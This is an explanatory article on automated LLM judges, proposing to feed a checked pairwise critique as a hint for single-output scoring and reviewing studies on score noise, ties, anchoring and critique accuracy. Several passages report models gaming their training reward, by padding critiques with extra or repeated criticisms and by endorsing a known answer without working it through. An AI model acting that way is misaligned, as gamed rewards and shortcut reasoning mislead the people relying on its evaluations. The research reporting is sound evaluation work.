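# Giving an automated judge an earlier comparison critique as a hint: steadier scores and the risk of anchoring

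## What the hint is and which problem it addresses

Developers often use one language model, called a judge, to evaluate the outputs of another. The judge receives a prompt containing the task, the output and a set of criteria, and returns an evaluation, usually with some reasoning. Developers use judges because human graders are slower and cost more, and because many tasks, such as summarising a document or answering an open question, have no single correct answer that a program could check against.

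Judging takes two main forms. In single-output scoring, which papers call pointwise scoring, the judge gives one output a score, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two outputs for the same task. In either form, it can also write a critique describing the strengths and defects of what it judged.

When a judge scores one output alone, its scores tend to vary from call to call and cluster near the top of the scale. Both problems are often milder when the judge compares two outputs. One could therefore compare the output with a rival first, check the resulting critique, and include it in the prompt as a hint when the judge scores the output alone. The hint may steady the score and direct the judge to a real defect, but it may also shift the score too far or lead the judge to miss other defects.

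### Why comparisons alone are not enough

A comparison can show which of two summaries is better, but not whether either is good. A team deciding whether an output is fit for release needs to know whether it meets a standard. So does a team monitoring a live system, where each answer comes with no other to compare it to. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, describe a third case, agent systems in which a judge checks each step against a criterion before the agent continues.

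Automated judges are also used in training. Reinforcement learning pushes a model toward outputs that earn a high reward, and a generative reward model supplies that reward by writing a critique and then a score or preference. *IRPM* (2026) describes one that learns from pairs of better and worse answers but reads only one answer at a time when in use. This takes fewer calls, since ranking sixteen candidates requires sixteen calls if each is scored separately and 120 if every pair is compared. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times longer than training with a pointwise judge on the same computing resources.

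### How noisy and how bunched single scores are

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, measured how consistently a judge model scores a single response. They took 5,000 prompts from a public dataset that pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. Twelve judge models scored each response ten times at temperature 0.7, which leaves some randomness in the choice of each word. For the steadiest judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, 70–80% of the scores matched the most frequent of the ten. For Llama 8B and Prometheus-v2 7B, 40–50% did, although Prometheus was trained specifically for judging.

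This spread is the call-to-call variance. Greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next word, removes the sampling noise. The judge then repeats its most probable score, which may still be wrong.

A separate problem is that judges bunch their scores together. On the 10-point scale, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1 gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8, and chosen responses often got more than 8. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a reference, since most responses look strong in isolation. They also measured how often the scores agreed with GPT-4's preference between the two responses. Strict agreement requires the preferred response to score higher, while lenient agreement also counts ties. On the 5-point scale, Llama 70B reached 50.1% strict and 92.6% lenient agreement, so it tied 42.5% of the pairs, while InternLM2.5 20B tied 69.0%.

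Qwen2.5 70B, which was very steady in the repeat test, gave tied scores to 51.8% of pairs on a five-point scale. A judge can be steady simply because it gives nearly everything the same high mark. A finer scale doesn't help much either. Moving Qwen2.5 70B from five points to ten raised its correct orderings from 35.7% to 38.9% of pairs, but also raised its wrong ones from 12.5% to 16.9%.

Ties are a problem when someone has to pick a winner. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. The scale ran from 0 to 100, but the judge used only about twenty distinct values. It tied 66.5% of the pairs, compared with 16.1% in the reference labels. In 99% of cases, at least two answers shared the top score, so the choice between them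 was left to chance.

The usual check, correlation across all answers, would not have revealed this. The scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47, which looks passable, but much of that agreement came from some prompts getting better answers than others in general. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. Picking the top-scoring answer to each prompt captured 21.0% of the gain that perfect selection would bring over random choice, a percentage Landesberg calls recovery.

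Averaging the scores from several calls, or ensembling, breaks many ties but improves accuracy only slightly. On a 500-prompt subset, averaging five scores cut the share of prompts with a tie for the top score from 99% to 29%, while accuracy rose from 48.4% to 51.4%. The choice of judge matters more. In a separate test on 500 prompts, recovery ranged from 18.6% with Llama-3.3-70B to 69.4% with GPT-5.2, so a team with a strong judge may have a much smaller problem to fix.

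### What a comparison adds

Landesberg also had the same judge score the responses in 7,000 pairs individually and compare them directly. Individual scoring tied 59.8% of the pairs and direct comparison tied 3.9%, while recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The set included 500 easy pairs, which make the overall results look better. Stronger evidence comes from the 3,662 pairs that individual scoring left tied although the reference labels favoured one side. Direct comparison was 78.5% accurate on these, so the judge could detect many differences that its scores did not show.

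*PersEvalBench* (2026), a test of whether judges can tell good from bad use of a user's history, shows the same pattern on 403 matched pairs. Scoring responses one at a time put the right one ahead in 63.0% of pairs, tied the two in 35.9%, and put the wrong one ahead in only about 1%. Comparing the two responses identified the right one in 89.0% of pairs.

Comparisons are also more consistent than single scores across repeated runs, at least for pictures. In *GenArena*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran one judge, Qwen3-VL 8B Instruct, five times on pairs of generated or edited images and videos. They measured its consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when all runs agree and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. To measure both methods the same way, they converted each pair of single scores into a preference or a tie. On GenAI-Bench, alpha was 0.7256 for single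 scores and 0.8628 for comparisons. On GEdit-Bench, it was 0.5169 and 0.6553, and the gaps were about the same size on two further sets. Because of the conversion, a change in the scores counted only when it changed the order. The results therefore give little information about how far the scores themselves moved, and no direct evidence about text.

### Winners without a difference

An automated judge that must pick the better of two answers will pick one even when neither is better. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) took 29 tasks, each with two good answers, and had two OpenAI judges (GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini) compare each pair 50 times and score each answer 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the comparisons went against the majority verdict for their pair. The figure was above 20% for 28% of the tasks and reached 56% in one case. Setting the temperature to zero lowered the averages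 to 2.8% and 7.9% but did not make the verdicts fully consistent.

Yet the average gap between the two answers' scores was only 0.19 points with one judge and 0.36 with the other, on a 10-point scale, and neither judge showed a statistically significant difference overall. Yagubyan concludes that forced choice can turn weak or nonexistent preferences into verdicts. The single scores were no more reliable, since 44.7% of their variance came from repeated calls on the same answers, and a single score had a margin of error of about ±1.2 points.

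That conclusion needs caution because real differences in opposite directions would cancel out in the significance test, which checks whether one set of answers beats the other across all 29 tasks. The answers also averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room for the scores to differ. Landesberg's tied pairs show that equal scores can hide a real difference, but Yagubyan's flips show that a judge can give a verdict without a stable preference, so the verdict alone can't establish which has happened.

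*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran the judge of Arena-Hard, a benchmark built on comparisons, without changing anything. The total score moved by about a point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. These changes matter for a hint because it depends on the individual outcome. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) finds that "which is better" is a far better-conditioned question than "what score", but reports that the order of presentation can introduce a bias 1.23 times the size of the median effect under study.

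Comparison does not always win, either:

- When Landesberg had every one of four candidates meet every other, selection by comparison recovered less than selection by single scores, 12.3% against 26.2% with GPT-4.1-mini and 68.6% against 79.8% in a 40-prompt pilot with GPT-5.
- *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference between the two forms, partly because many models gave every text the same score. Where the scores did vary, they could beat comparison clearly.
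- In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), single scores tended to work better and cost less. They were averages weighted by the probability the model assigned to each possible score, which makes them finer than ordinary ones.

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that comparing answers can be less accurate than scoring them singly when the worse answer looks polished but ignores the instruction. On these adversarial pairs, GPT-4o-mini agreed with human preferences 68.0% of the time when comparing and 78.1% when scoring singly. On ordinary pairs, comparing did better, with 67.2% agreement against 61.7%. The researchers also read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 accurately described the worse answer's weaknesses, even though the judge had chosen that answer. This is a good reason to pass on the critique without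 the verdict.

### The procedure in four steps

1. Compare the output with a rival for the same task, and have the judge write a critique.
2. Check each claim in the critique against the task and its source material, and drop the claims that fail. What remains is a validated critique. A correct verdict is not enough, because the reasons behind it can still be wrong.
3. Rewrite the critique as a hint that concerns one output only, without the rival.
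4. Score the output alone in a fresh call, with the hint in the prompt.

The following example, used throughout, is invented. Patients in a trial received 10 mg of a drug per day, and a model has summarised the trial report. Its summary gives the dose as 100 mg, omits a side effect, and presents a modest benefit as proof that the drug works. A second model's summary gives the correct dose but has the other two defects.

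The judge compares the summaries and prefers the second. In its critique of the first, it mentions only the wrong dose, because the dose is the only one of the three points on which the summaries differ. A check against the trial report confirms the error. The hint then lists the dose error, 100 mg where the report has 10 mg, and the judge scores the first summary with that hint in view. The missing side effect and the overstated conclusion are unlisted defects, which the judge will have to find unaided. Checking the critique in step 2 would not have revealed them, since every claim in it was true.

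### Steadier, fairer or merely lower

A hint can change both the variance and the bias of a judge's scores, which are easy to confuse. Variance is the spread of the scores when the same judge scores the same output again. Bias is the distance between their average and the score the output deserves. Suppose a careful expert would give the drug summary 3 out of 10, and five calls without a hint return 5, 8, 6, 9 and 7. The scores vary widely, and their average of 7 is four points too high. With the hint, five calls might return 4, 3, 4, 4 and 3, which are less spread out and closer to the expert's score. They might also return 1 every time, which would eliminate the variance but leave the scores two points too low. Ensembling would not reveal this error, because every call contains the same hint.

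A drop in the score therefore does not by itself indicate a problem. A tenfold dosing error is a serious fault in a medical summary, and a judge that missed it before should lower the score when the hint points it out. Anchoring occurs when supplied information influences the judge more than its value as evidence justifies. If someone corrects the dose in the summary but leaves the old hint in the prompt, a judge that weighs evidence will find the dose correct and ignore the hint. An anchored judge will keep scoring the summary low and may report the wrong dose again, which would now be a false alarm, meaning a reported defect that the output does not have.

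### What kind of evidence exists

No published study appears to test all four steps together. The evidence comes from studies of the separate parts and of similar information placed in a judge's prompt.

*Crowd Comparative Reasoning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the most similar method. It compares two candidate answers with a set of extra answers, selects critiques from those comparisons, removes the verdicts, and shows the rest to the judge before it chooses between the candidates. With GPT-4o as the judge and 16 such critiques, average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 73.6% to 80.3%. A majority vote over 16 ordinary judgments reached only 76.7%, so the gain did not come from repetition alone. But the judge still chooses between two answers, no one checks the individual claims, and the study doesn't measure how much a score varies between calls.

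Zangooei and colleagues train their judge with comparisons, then have it judge single outputs. For each training example, they generate a counterpart meant to receive the opposite label, and keep the pair only if a separate model confirms the intended verdict in both orders of presentation. Adding these pairs raised the judge's average score on six yes-or-no criteria from 87.9 to 90.4 (macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives both labels equal weight). Training on comparisons therefore helped the judge assess single outputs, but a critique in the prompt may not have the same effect.

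*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a working prompt for the rewriting step. The prompt instructs a judge that has just compared two answers to write its critique as though only one existed. The model in training uses that critique to improve its answer, but no judge uses it for scoring.

Two studies put scores in the prompt instead of critiques. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) shows the judge a different example from the same category, along with its score, to make scoring more consistent. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) covers the harmful case, in which earlier scores included only as background data pulled new ratings toward them. Hints may not pull ratings by the same amount, because the judge can check a hint about a dose against the trial report but cannot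 verify a bare score.

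## Producing and checking the comparison critique

A comparison produces a verdict and a critique, but only the critique goes into the hint. Turning it into a list of checked claims takes five steps:

1. Compare the two outputs twice, swapping the order in which the judge sees them.
2. Keep the critiques only if both runs prefer the same output.
3. Split the critiques into single claims and merge duplicates.
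4. Check each claim against the output, the task and any source material.
5. Discard every claim that fails the check or is too vague to check.

Steps 1 and 2 test the verdict, and the remaining steps test the text of the critique. The text needs its own test because judges often reach the right verdict but write a poor critique.

### Comparing in both orders

Swapping the order of the outputs catches a judge that always picks the first one. It will name a different output in each run, so its critiques will always fail the check. Random picks are harder to catch because they name the same output in both runs half the time. A judge that consistently favors longer answers will always pass, since it picks the longer one in either order. Forced choices between nearly equal outputs can also change from call to call, so repeating each order makes the test stricter but requires more calls.

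Benchmarks often average results across the two orders instead of filtering. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a generative reward model to write better critiques, measures accuracy on pairs of creative-writing samples in both orders and reports the mean. Two critiques that favour opposite sides can't be averaged the way accuracy figures can, so it is simpler to drop the pair when producing a hint.

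Dropping a critique because the judge picked the wrong output loses some true claims, since the judge may still describe that output's weaknesses accurately, as in *The Comparative Trap*. A team with few comparisons could still check the critique's claims, because the accuracy of a claim about a dose, for example, doesn't depend on which summary won.

### Why a correct verdict does not validate a critique

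A comparison has only two possible verdicts, so a judge can pick the right one by luck or for a reason unrelated to the real defect. In mathematics problems, by contrast, invalid reasoning rarely leads to the right number.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, tested models on mathematics and on comparisons from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people chose between two answers and explained their choice in writing. In mathematics, correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare. In the comparisons, the critique behind a correct verdict was flawed in 26.10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for a reward model with 7 billion parameters. These models are old by now, and stronger judges may well do better.

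In one example, about the causes of the French Revolution, the judge correctly prefers answer A and praises its structure, but it also writes that both answers are factually correct. According to the human critique, answer B has historical inaccuracies. A judge given the first critique as a hint for scoring B would read that B has no factual errors, even though the critique's verdict was right.

A critique counted as "flawed" in these percentages can still be true. Wang and colleagues had a model compare the main points of each critique with those of the human critique. The similarity score, F1, combines the share of the judge's points that the human also made with the share of the human's points that the judge made. *EnGRICH* reuses this measure and counts a critique as flawed if it scores 0.5 or less. If the human gave three main reasons and the judge gave one of them and nothing else,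 the shares are 1 and 1/3, and F1 is exactly 0.5. That critique counts as flawed although everything in it is true, and a true but petty complaint counts as flawed too.

The measure can also score a critique too high. Under its scoring prompt, if the human critique identifies a fatal error, such as a critical factual mistake, only that error counts. A tenfold dosing error would presumably qualify. The critique in the drug example, which mentions only the dose, could then get full marks even though it leaves out two other defects.

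Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques in this study. This doesn't necessarily contradict the accurate explanations in *The Comparative Trap*, because F1 measures more than accuracy. The judge's points must match the human's in both content and direction, so a judge that argues for the wrong answer will share few points with a human who argued against it.

### How many of the human reasons a judge finds

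*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a finer measure, called rationale consistency. It works as follows:

1. GPT-5 splits the human explanation of a preference into single reasons. The test set has 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, with three to seven reasons each.
2. The judge compares the same two answers and lists its five most important reasons.
3. Another model matches the two lists. Each of the judge's reasons can match at most one human reason, and each match gets a score from 0 to 1. Vague statements get 0.
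4. The sum of the match scores, divided by the number of human reasons, gives the result for that comparison. Rationale consistency is the average over all comparisons.

The best of 19 models reached only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini picked the preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The choice of matching model made little difference to the scores.

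In one case from the paper, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips, with the idea of playing in advance to relieve stress. The experts preferred answer B. They noted that answer A left out the name, used hashtags and broke the limit, and that B failed to mention playing in advance. Both judges also chose B. o3 found three of these four points, but o3-mini found none and instead credited B for its heading, "Under 100 Characters", without counting the characters in either answer.

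That heading does exist, so o3-mini's claim would pass a check for accuracy. But a hint could be entirely accurate and contain only trivia, so the check also has to cover whether each point matters for the task.

Rationale consistency measures the share of the human reasons that the judge recovered. A judge's reason may be true even if it matches none of them, so a score of 0.4 does not mean that 60% of the judge's reasons are false. The limit of five reasons can also lower the score when the human list has six or seven.

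A judge's training also matters. Many generative reward models learn only from whether their verdict was right. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, this kind of training lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, but also rewarding the model for matching the human reasons raised it to 0.37. On a separate creative-writing set, the combined reward raised consistency only from 0.24 to 0.25, while verdict-only training lowered it to 0.17.

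Verdict-only training also made vague reasons more common, and the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 17.76% to 61.97%. With the added reward, that share fell to 0.05%. A judge trained only on verdicts may therefore be a poor source of hints even if its verdicts are accurate, because a remark such as "B is more detailed" leaves little to check.

### Splitting the critique into claims

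A sentence in a critique often contains several claims, some true and some not. Splitting them allows the true ones to survive.

The two papers that publish prompts for this step take different approaches. The prompt in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* cleans up human feedback by keeping specific problems, removing vague remarks, merging duplicates and leaving out statements that contradict each other. It may add details from the evaluated answers to make a vague remark concrete. The researchers inspected 93 results by hand and found them faithful to the original feedback.

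The prompt in *EnGRICH* is for critiques written by models. It forbids fixing the critique, so mistakes and vague praise stay as they are, and it requires a word-for-word excerpt from the critique to support each claim. It leaves out only bare verdicts, formatting and introductions.

The stricter prompt seems the better starting point for a hint. If the model that splits the critique is also allowed to improve it, it may turn "the numbers look wrong" into a specific criticism that the judge never made. Even if that criticism is true, nobody could trace it back to the comparison.

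### Checking each claim

Return to the drug-trial example, and call the summary to be scored A and its rival B. Suppose the critique of A had been less tidy and contained four claims instead of one. The check might go like this:

| Claim about summary A | What the check finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| It gives the dose as 100 mg, but the report has 10 mg | Both figures are correct | Keep |
| It omits the length of the trial | The length is in the last sentence | Discard as false |
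| It is less reliable than B | The claim points to no passage | Discard as too vague |
| Its sentences are longer than B's | True, but the task set no such limit | Discard as irrelevant |

Checking even the simple claim about the dose requires two lookups, one in the summary and one in the trial report. A checker that skips the summary could miss that the critique blames A for an error in B. Claims about omissions take more work to check, because the checker has to read the whole summary. Checking a claim that the conclusion is overstated requires judgment, and the checker may be no better at that than the judge.

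It is unclear how far a model can be trusted to check critiques. Wang and colleagues tried several methods on 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand as correct or incorrect. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 73.5% of the labels when it graded the critiques directly, and with 91.8% when it instead measured their similarity to the core points of a human critique. The same change raised GPT-5 mini's agreement from 49.0% to 85.7%.

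Gemini went from 36 critiques right to 45. The highest result was 46, for a method that measured only how many of the human's points the critique covered, including minor ones. A difference of one critique means little in such a small sample. The gap between direct grading and using human critiques is more convincing, especially as it appears with all three models tested.

The comparison was uneven, however, because the similarity methods had a human critique to consult, while the direct grader had only the task and the answers. In ordinary use, there is usually no human critique. The result still suggests that a checker needs a reliable reference, and the trial report can serve as one for the drug summary. The direct grader also had to pass or fail each critique as a whole, so the test did not measure how well individual claims can be checked against a source.

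### Claim-by-claim verification in EnGRICH

*EnGRICH* does check critiques point by point, but in the opposite direction. During training, one model reads the task and both answers and writes a rubric of one to five points that a good critique should make. Another model, the verifier, compares the critique with each point and assigns a label:

- MATCH, if the critique covers every essential part of the point correctly.
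- INCORRECT, if it contradicts an essential part.
- MISSING, if it omits the point or covers it only partly, without contradicting it.

A critique with m matches, u missing points and e incorrect points scores 2m / (2m + u + 2e), so an incorrect point lowers the score more than a missing one. If the rubric for the drug example listed all three defects of summary A, a critique that mentioned only the dose would have one match and two missing points, for a score of 2 / (2 + 2), or 0.5.

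If that critique also made a false claim, such as that A omits the length of the trial, the score would stay at 0.5 as long as the rubric has no point about the trial's length. The verifier checks the critique for each point in the rubric, so it can miss a false claim about anything else. Validating a hint requires checking each claim in the critique against the output.

The method nonetheless improves a model's critiques. After the full training, 17.14% of correct verdicts from a reward model built on Gemma 3 12B had flawed critiques, compared with 25.81% when Li and colleagues removed the score from the reward. Critiques therefore still need checking after better training, though less than before.

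### Critiques written with the answer in view

Telling the judge which output is better before it writes its critique might help it concentrate on the reasons. A similar method helped produce training data for DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model from 2025. The model writes principles for judging a task, critiques the answers and then scores them. Sampled critiques were kept if their scores agreed with the known preference. In a variant called hinted sampling, the prompt also included the correct preference, which made the scores more likely to agree.

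The developers reported that the resulting critiques sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. A model that already knows which solution to a mathematics problem is correct can endorse it without working through the steps. Its correct verdict is not evidence of a good critique, because the verdict was in the prompt. The developers took these shortcuts as a reason to continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model has to judge without being given the answer.

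The shortcut seen with DeepSeek-GRM's hint could also occur when producing a comparison critique, although that hint differs from the kind used in single-output scoring. The comparison with the outputs in swapped order should therefore be a fresh call that does not contain the earlier verdict. It also makes sense to withhold the verdict from the model that checks the claims, since it can check a dose, for example, without knowing which output won.

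*EnGRICH* uses a version of this precaution. When all eight attempts at a comparison choose the wrong answer, the model gets one of the failed critiques, along with the rubric and the verifier's labels, and revises it. The prompt doesn't include the correct preference or say that the attempt failed, so the model cannot simply switch its choice. It also includes an instruction to check the rubric's points against the original answers. The share of flawed critiques was 17.14% with this revision step and 19.92% without it.

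Even so, the training procedure accepts a revision if its format and verdict are correct. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this alone does not show that the evidence in the critique has improved.

### True claims and complete lists

If the checks are reliable, validation establishes that the listed claims are true. It does not establish that the list is complete. These are separate properties:

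- Precision is the share of the listed claims that are true.
- Completeness, which papers usually call recall, is the share of the output's defects that the list contains.

The critique in the original drug example makes one claim, which is true, so its precision is 100%. It covers one of Summary A's three defects, so its completeness is one third.

Discarding claims can raise precision, but it can't make the list more complete, and it makes the list less complete if the checker rejects a true claim. Such losses are unlikely to be random. A strict checker will tend to keep claims about factual errors, such as a wrong dose, because they are easy to confirm, and drop claims about matters of judgment, such as an overstated conclusion, because they are open to argument. The validated list may therefore give a skewed picture of the output.

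Asking for more claims creates the reverse problem. Wang and colleagues at first rewarded their model for covering as many of the human's points as possible. It learned to write too many criticisms, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark performance. They switched to F1, which also penalises points that the human did not make. Late in training, the model began to repeat identical criticisms, so they added a check for repetition.

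Someone producing a hint has more freedom, because a checker reviews the claims before the judge sees them. They can reasonably ask for a long list of claims and then prune it, provided the checker is good enough to remove the padding.

### Defects that both outputs share

A more basic limitation of comparisons is that they can miss defects that both outputs share, because the judge looks for reasons to prefer one output over the other. In the drug example, both summaries omit the side effect and overstate the benefit, so a critique that mentions only the dose fully explains the preference. Swapping the order of the summaries does not help, because both still have these defects.

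The measures described above can also miss defects that both outputs share. The rubric prompt in *EnGRICH* specifies "decisive" points, and a shared defect doesn't help decide between the outputs. A rubric for the two summaries might therefore list only the dose, and the same critique would then score 1 instead of 0.5. Human explanations of a preference are likely to have similar gaps. None of these studies measures how often comparisons overlook shared defects.

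The wording of the comparison prompt may help the critique include defects that did not affect the outcome. *EnGRICH* uses one prompt that asks for the important strengths and weaknesses of both answers, and another that asks for a brief summary of the reasons for the choice. The second encourages the judge to write only about differences. The first at least allows it to mention other defects, though the paper does not test whether judges do so. The human evaluators in HelpSteer3 commented on each answer separately as well as comparing them, which may be why the experts' list for the Tips advertisements included a fault in the answer they preferred.

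Using several rivals should also help, because a defect then stays hidden only if every rival has it. Suppose a third summary mentions the side effect but overstates the benefit. Comparing A with that summary could reveal the missing side effect, leaving only the overstated benefit undetected. A summary by a careful expert could reveal all three defects, but few teams have one for every output. Several summaries from the same model are a weaker substitute, because they may all leave out the same side effect.

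## Turning the critique into a hint for one output

The checks leave a list of true claims, but a judge that sees only one output can't use all of them as written. "Worse than B on dosage" means little if the judge hasn't seen B. The hint's writer has to decide which output to describe, how much to include and how certain to sound, then reword each claim so it makes sense without the other output.

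### Which output the hint describes

The obvious choice is to make the hint about the output that the judge is about to score, because the judge can then check each claim against the text. The drawback is that every output needs its own comparison.

A hint can instead describe another output for the same task. Suppose an existing critique of summary B mentions the missing side effect and the overstated benefit. Showing it to the judge of summary A takes almost no extra work and would point to two defects that A shares. But B gives the right dose, and if the critique praises that, a judge that mistakes it for a critique of A may accept A's wrong dose.

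The last option is to name defects common in such tasks: "Summaries of trial reports often misstate doses, leave out side effects or overstate benefits." This covers all three defects in summary A and makes no claim about A that could be false, but the judge has to find the defects itself. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses general hints like this to improve answers. A judge reads an answer and picks one to three points from a fixed list, such as VERIFY_FACTS (check factual claims and correct unsupported ones). A second call sees the answer and the chosen points, but not the scoring criteria, and writes concrete feedback.

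An experiment in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* gives a rough idea of what a specific critique adds. Qwen3 8B revised its solutions to 500 mathematics problems that it had failed in all four attempts. When the only feedback was that the solution was wrong, no revision was correct. With other failed attempts in the prompt, 6.65% were correct. With a critique of the solution instead, 17.0% were correct, and with both, 17.55%. The specific critique accounted for most of the improvement, but revising is a different task from scoring, and the other attempts came without any analysis of their errors.

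### From relative to absolute claims

A comparison establishes how A relates to B, while a score should depend on how A relates to the task and its source. Rewording "worse than B on dosage" therefore takes three steps:

1. Find the passage in A that the claim is about. It gives the dose as 100 mg per day.
2. Find what A should have, using the task or the source. The trial report has 10 mg per day.
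3. Put the two side by side and leave B out: "The summary gives the dose as 100 mg per day; the trial report has 10 mg."

The standard in step 2 shouldn't come from B, because B can be wrong too. If B mentions a follow-up visit that never took place, the critique "A omits the follow-up visit that B mentions" is true. But the hint "A omits the follow-up visit" would lead the judge to penalize A for leaving out something that never happened.

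Some relative claims have no absolute version. "Less detailed than B" could become "does not give the number of patients" if the task asks for that number. If nobody can name a missing detail that matters, the hint should omit the claim. The same applies to "less clear than B", which may only mean that B is exceptionally clear.

The pairwise prompt in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* does much of this in one call by asking for a critique that reads as if only one answer existed. The judge puts its comparison, critique and verdict in separately marked parts, so a program can pass on the critique alone. The critique may not mention or hint at another answer, or copy or paraphrase that answer's content. It should cover the judged answer's strengths and any missing, incorrect, unsafe or irrelevant parts, and suggest concrete fixes.

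This prompt needs changes before it can produce hints for scoring. Response B in the paper is a high-quality reference answer, and the judge should trust an ordinary rival answer less. Suggested fixes are useful for revising an answer but not for scoring it. The ban on paraphrasing B could also make the judge leave out the correct dose, because the dose appears in B as well as in the trial report. The prompt should therefore explicitly allow facts from the source.

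Because one call does both the comparing and the rewording, the claims have to be checked afterwards. Even claims that passed an earlier check are worth checking again, since rewording can introduce errors, such as changing "10 mg per day" to "10 mg per tablet".

### What to include and what to leave out

A useful entry includes the defect, its location and the evidence for it. "The dose is wrong" gives only the defect, so the judge would have to trust it or search for the error. If the hint also identifies the summary sentence with 100 mg and the report section with 10 mg, the judge can confirm the error in two lookups. These details also make an outdated hint easier to recognise, because the judge won't find 100 mg in that sentence if someone has since corrected the summary. An omission has no location in the summary, so the hint should point to the source passage that the summary left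 out.

Severity is harder to state in a hint. "Ten times the correct dose" follows from the two figures, but "a critical error" is part of the judgment the judge is supposed to make. If a wrong dose should cap the score, that rule belongs in the scoring criteria, where it applies to every summary, not just those with a hint.

The hint should leave out verdicts and scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* found that an earlier score can pull the new one toward it even when the earlier score is irrelevant. But deleting the number may not be enough. *IRPM* removed the scores from 2,000 critiques and had GPT-5 guess them, and the guesses correlated with the real scores at 0.89. These were full critiques of single answers, and a phrase like "excellent overall, with one slip" is nearly a score. The hint should therefore also leave out general praise and blame. A list of specific defects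 will still affect the judge's opinion, as evidence should.

Strengths can stay in the hint if they are just as specific. "Correctly names the drug" is checkable, but "otherwise accurate" would be false for summary A and might stop the judge from looking for its other defects.

### Fact, note or question

The same point about the dose can have a different standing in the hint:

- As an established fact: "The summary gives the dose as 100 mg; the trial report has 10 mg."
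- As an unverified note: "An earlier review reported a wrong dose. Nobody has confirmed this."
- As a question: "Does the dose in the summary match the trial report?"

The hint should state as fact only what the check established. Both dose figures are easy to confirm, so the hint can present the mismatch as a fact. Whether the summary overstates the benefit is more open to argument, so it is better to ask, "Does the evidence in the report support the summary's conclusion?" A neutral question can't be false, but a judge may still infer from it that something is wrong.

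The unverified note seems the weakest choice. It presents the judge with an unconfirmed accusation, which the judge may not check despite the label. It is better to check the claim before writing the hint or, if it can't be checked, to use a question, which points the judge to the same issue without the accusation.

### The drug-trial hint before and after

Suppose the comparison produced this critique, with the four claims checked earlier plus a verdict and a score:

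> Summary B is better. Summary A is less reliable than B and does worse on dosage, giving 100 mg where B correctly gives 10 mg. A also omits the trial's length, and its sentences are longer than B's. I would give A 3 out of 10.

Only the claim about the dose passed the check. The finished hint might read:

> An earlier check found an error in the summary you are about to score. The first sentence gives the dose as 100 mg per day, but the methods section of the trial report gives it as 10 mg per day. Confirm this against both texts. If the summary does not contain the error, ignore this note. The check did not cover everything, so assess the whole summary against all the criteria before you score it.

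The hint omits Summary B, the verdict and the score. It also omits the false claim about the trial's length, the vague remark about reliability and the irrelevant one about sentence length. It now gives the location of the dose in each text and uses the trial report as the standard instead of B.

The hint's last paragraph is there because the critique missed two defects. It doesn't reveal them, and a judge may not follow it. Adding the general warning about doses, side effects and benefits would direct the judge to both defects, but someone would have to choose that list from experience with such summaries in general.

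### What reading a critique does to a reward model

Reward models provide the longest-running evidence on whether a critique improves a score. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, worked with reward models that output only a number. They had a language model critique each answer separately, attached the critique to the answer, and trained the reward model on 5,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The test answers came with critiques from the same writer. This table gives the share of pairs in which the better answer scored higher, for the reasoning part of the benchmark RewardBench:

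| Reward model built on | No critiques | Critiques by LLaMA2 7B Chat | Critiques by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B, base version | 54.5% | 43.1% | 75.0% |
| Command 35B, base version | 71.8% | 73.9% | 85.3% |
| Command R 35B, already trained on preferences | 90.3% | 74.5% | 87.1% |

Strong critiques helped both base models considerably, while weak ones harmed the smaller one. The model that had already learned from many preferences did better without critiques. On another test set, PandaLM, critiques from each of the six writers lowered its accuracy from 63.4% to between 51% and 55%. But GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised its accuracy on RewardBench's trick questions from 73.9% to 82.5%. A capable judge may therefore benefit from a hint mainly where it is easily misled, and do worse with one elsewhere.

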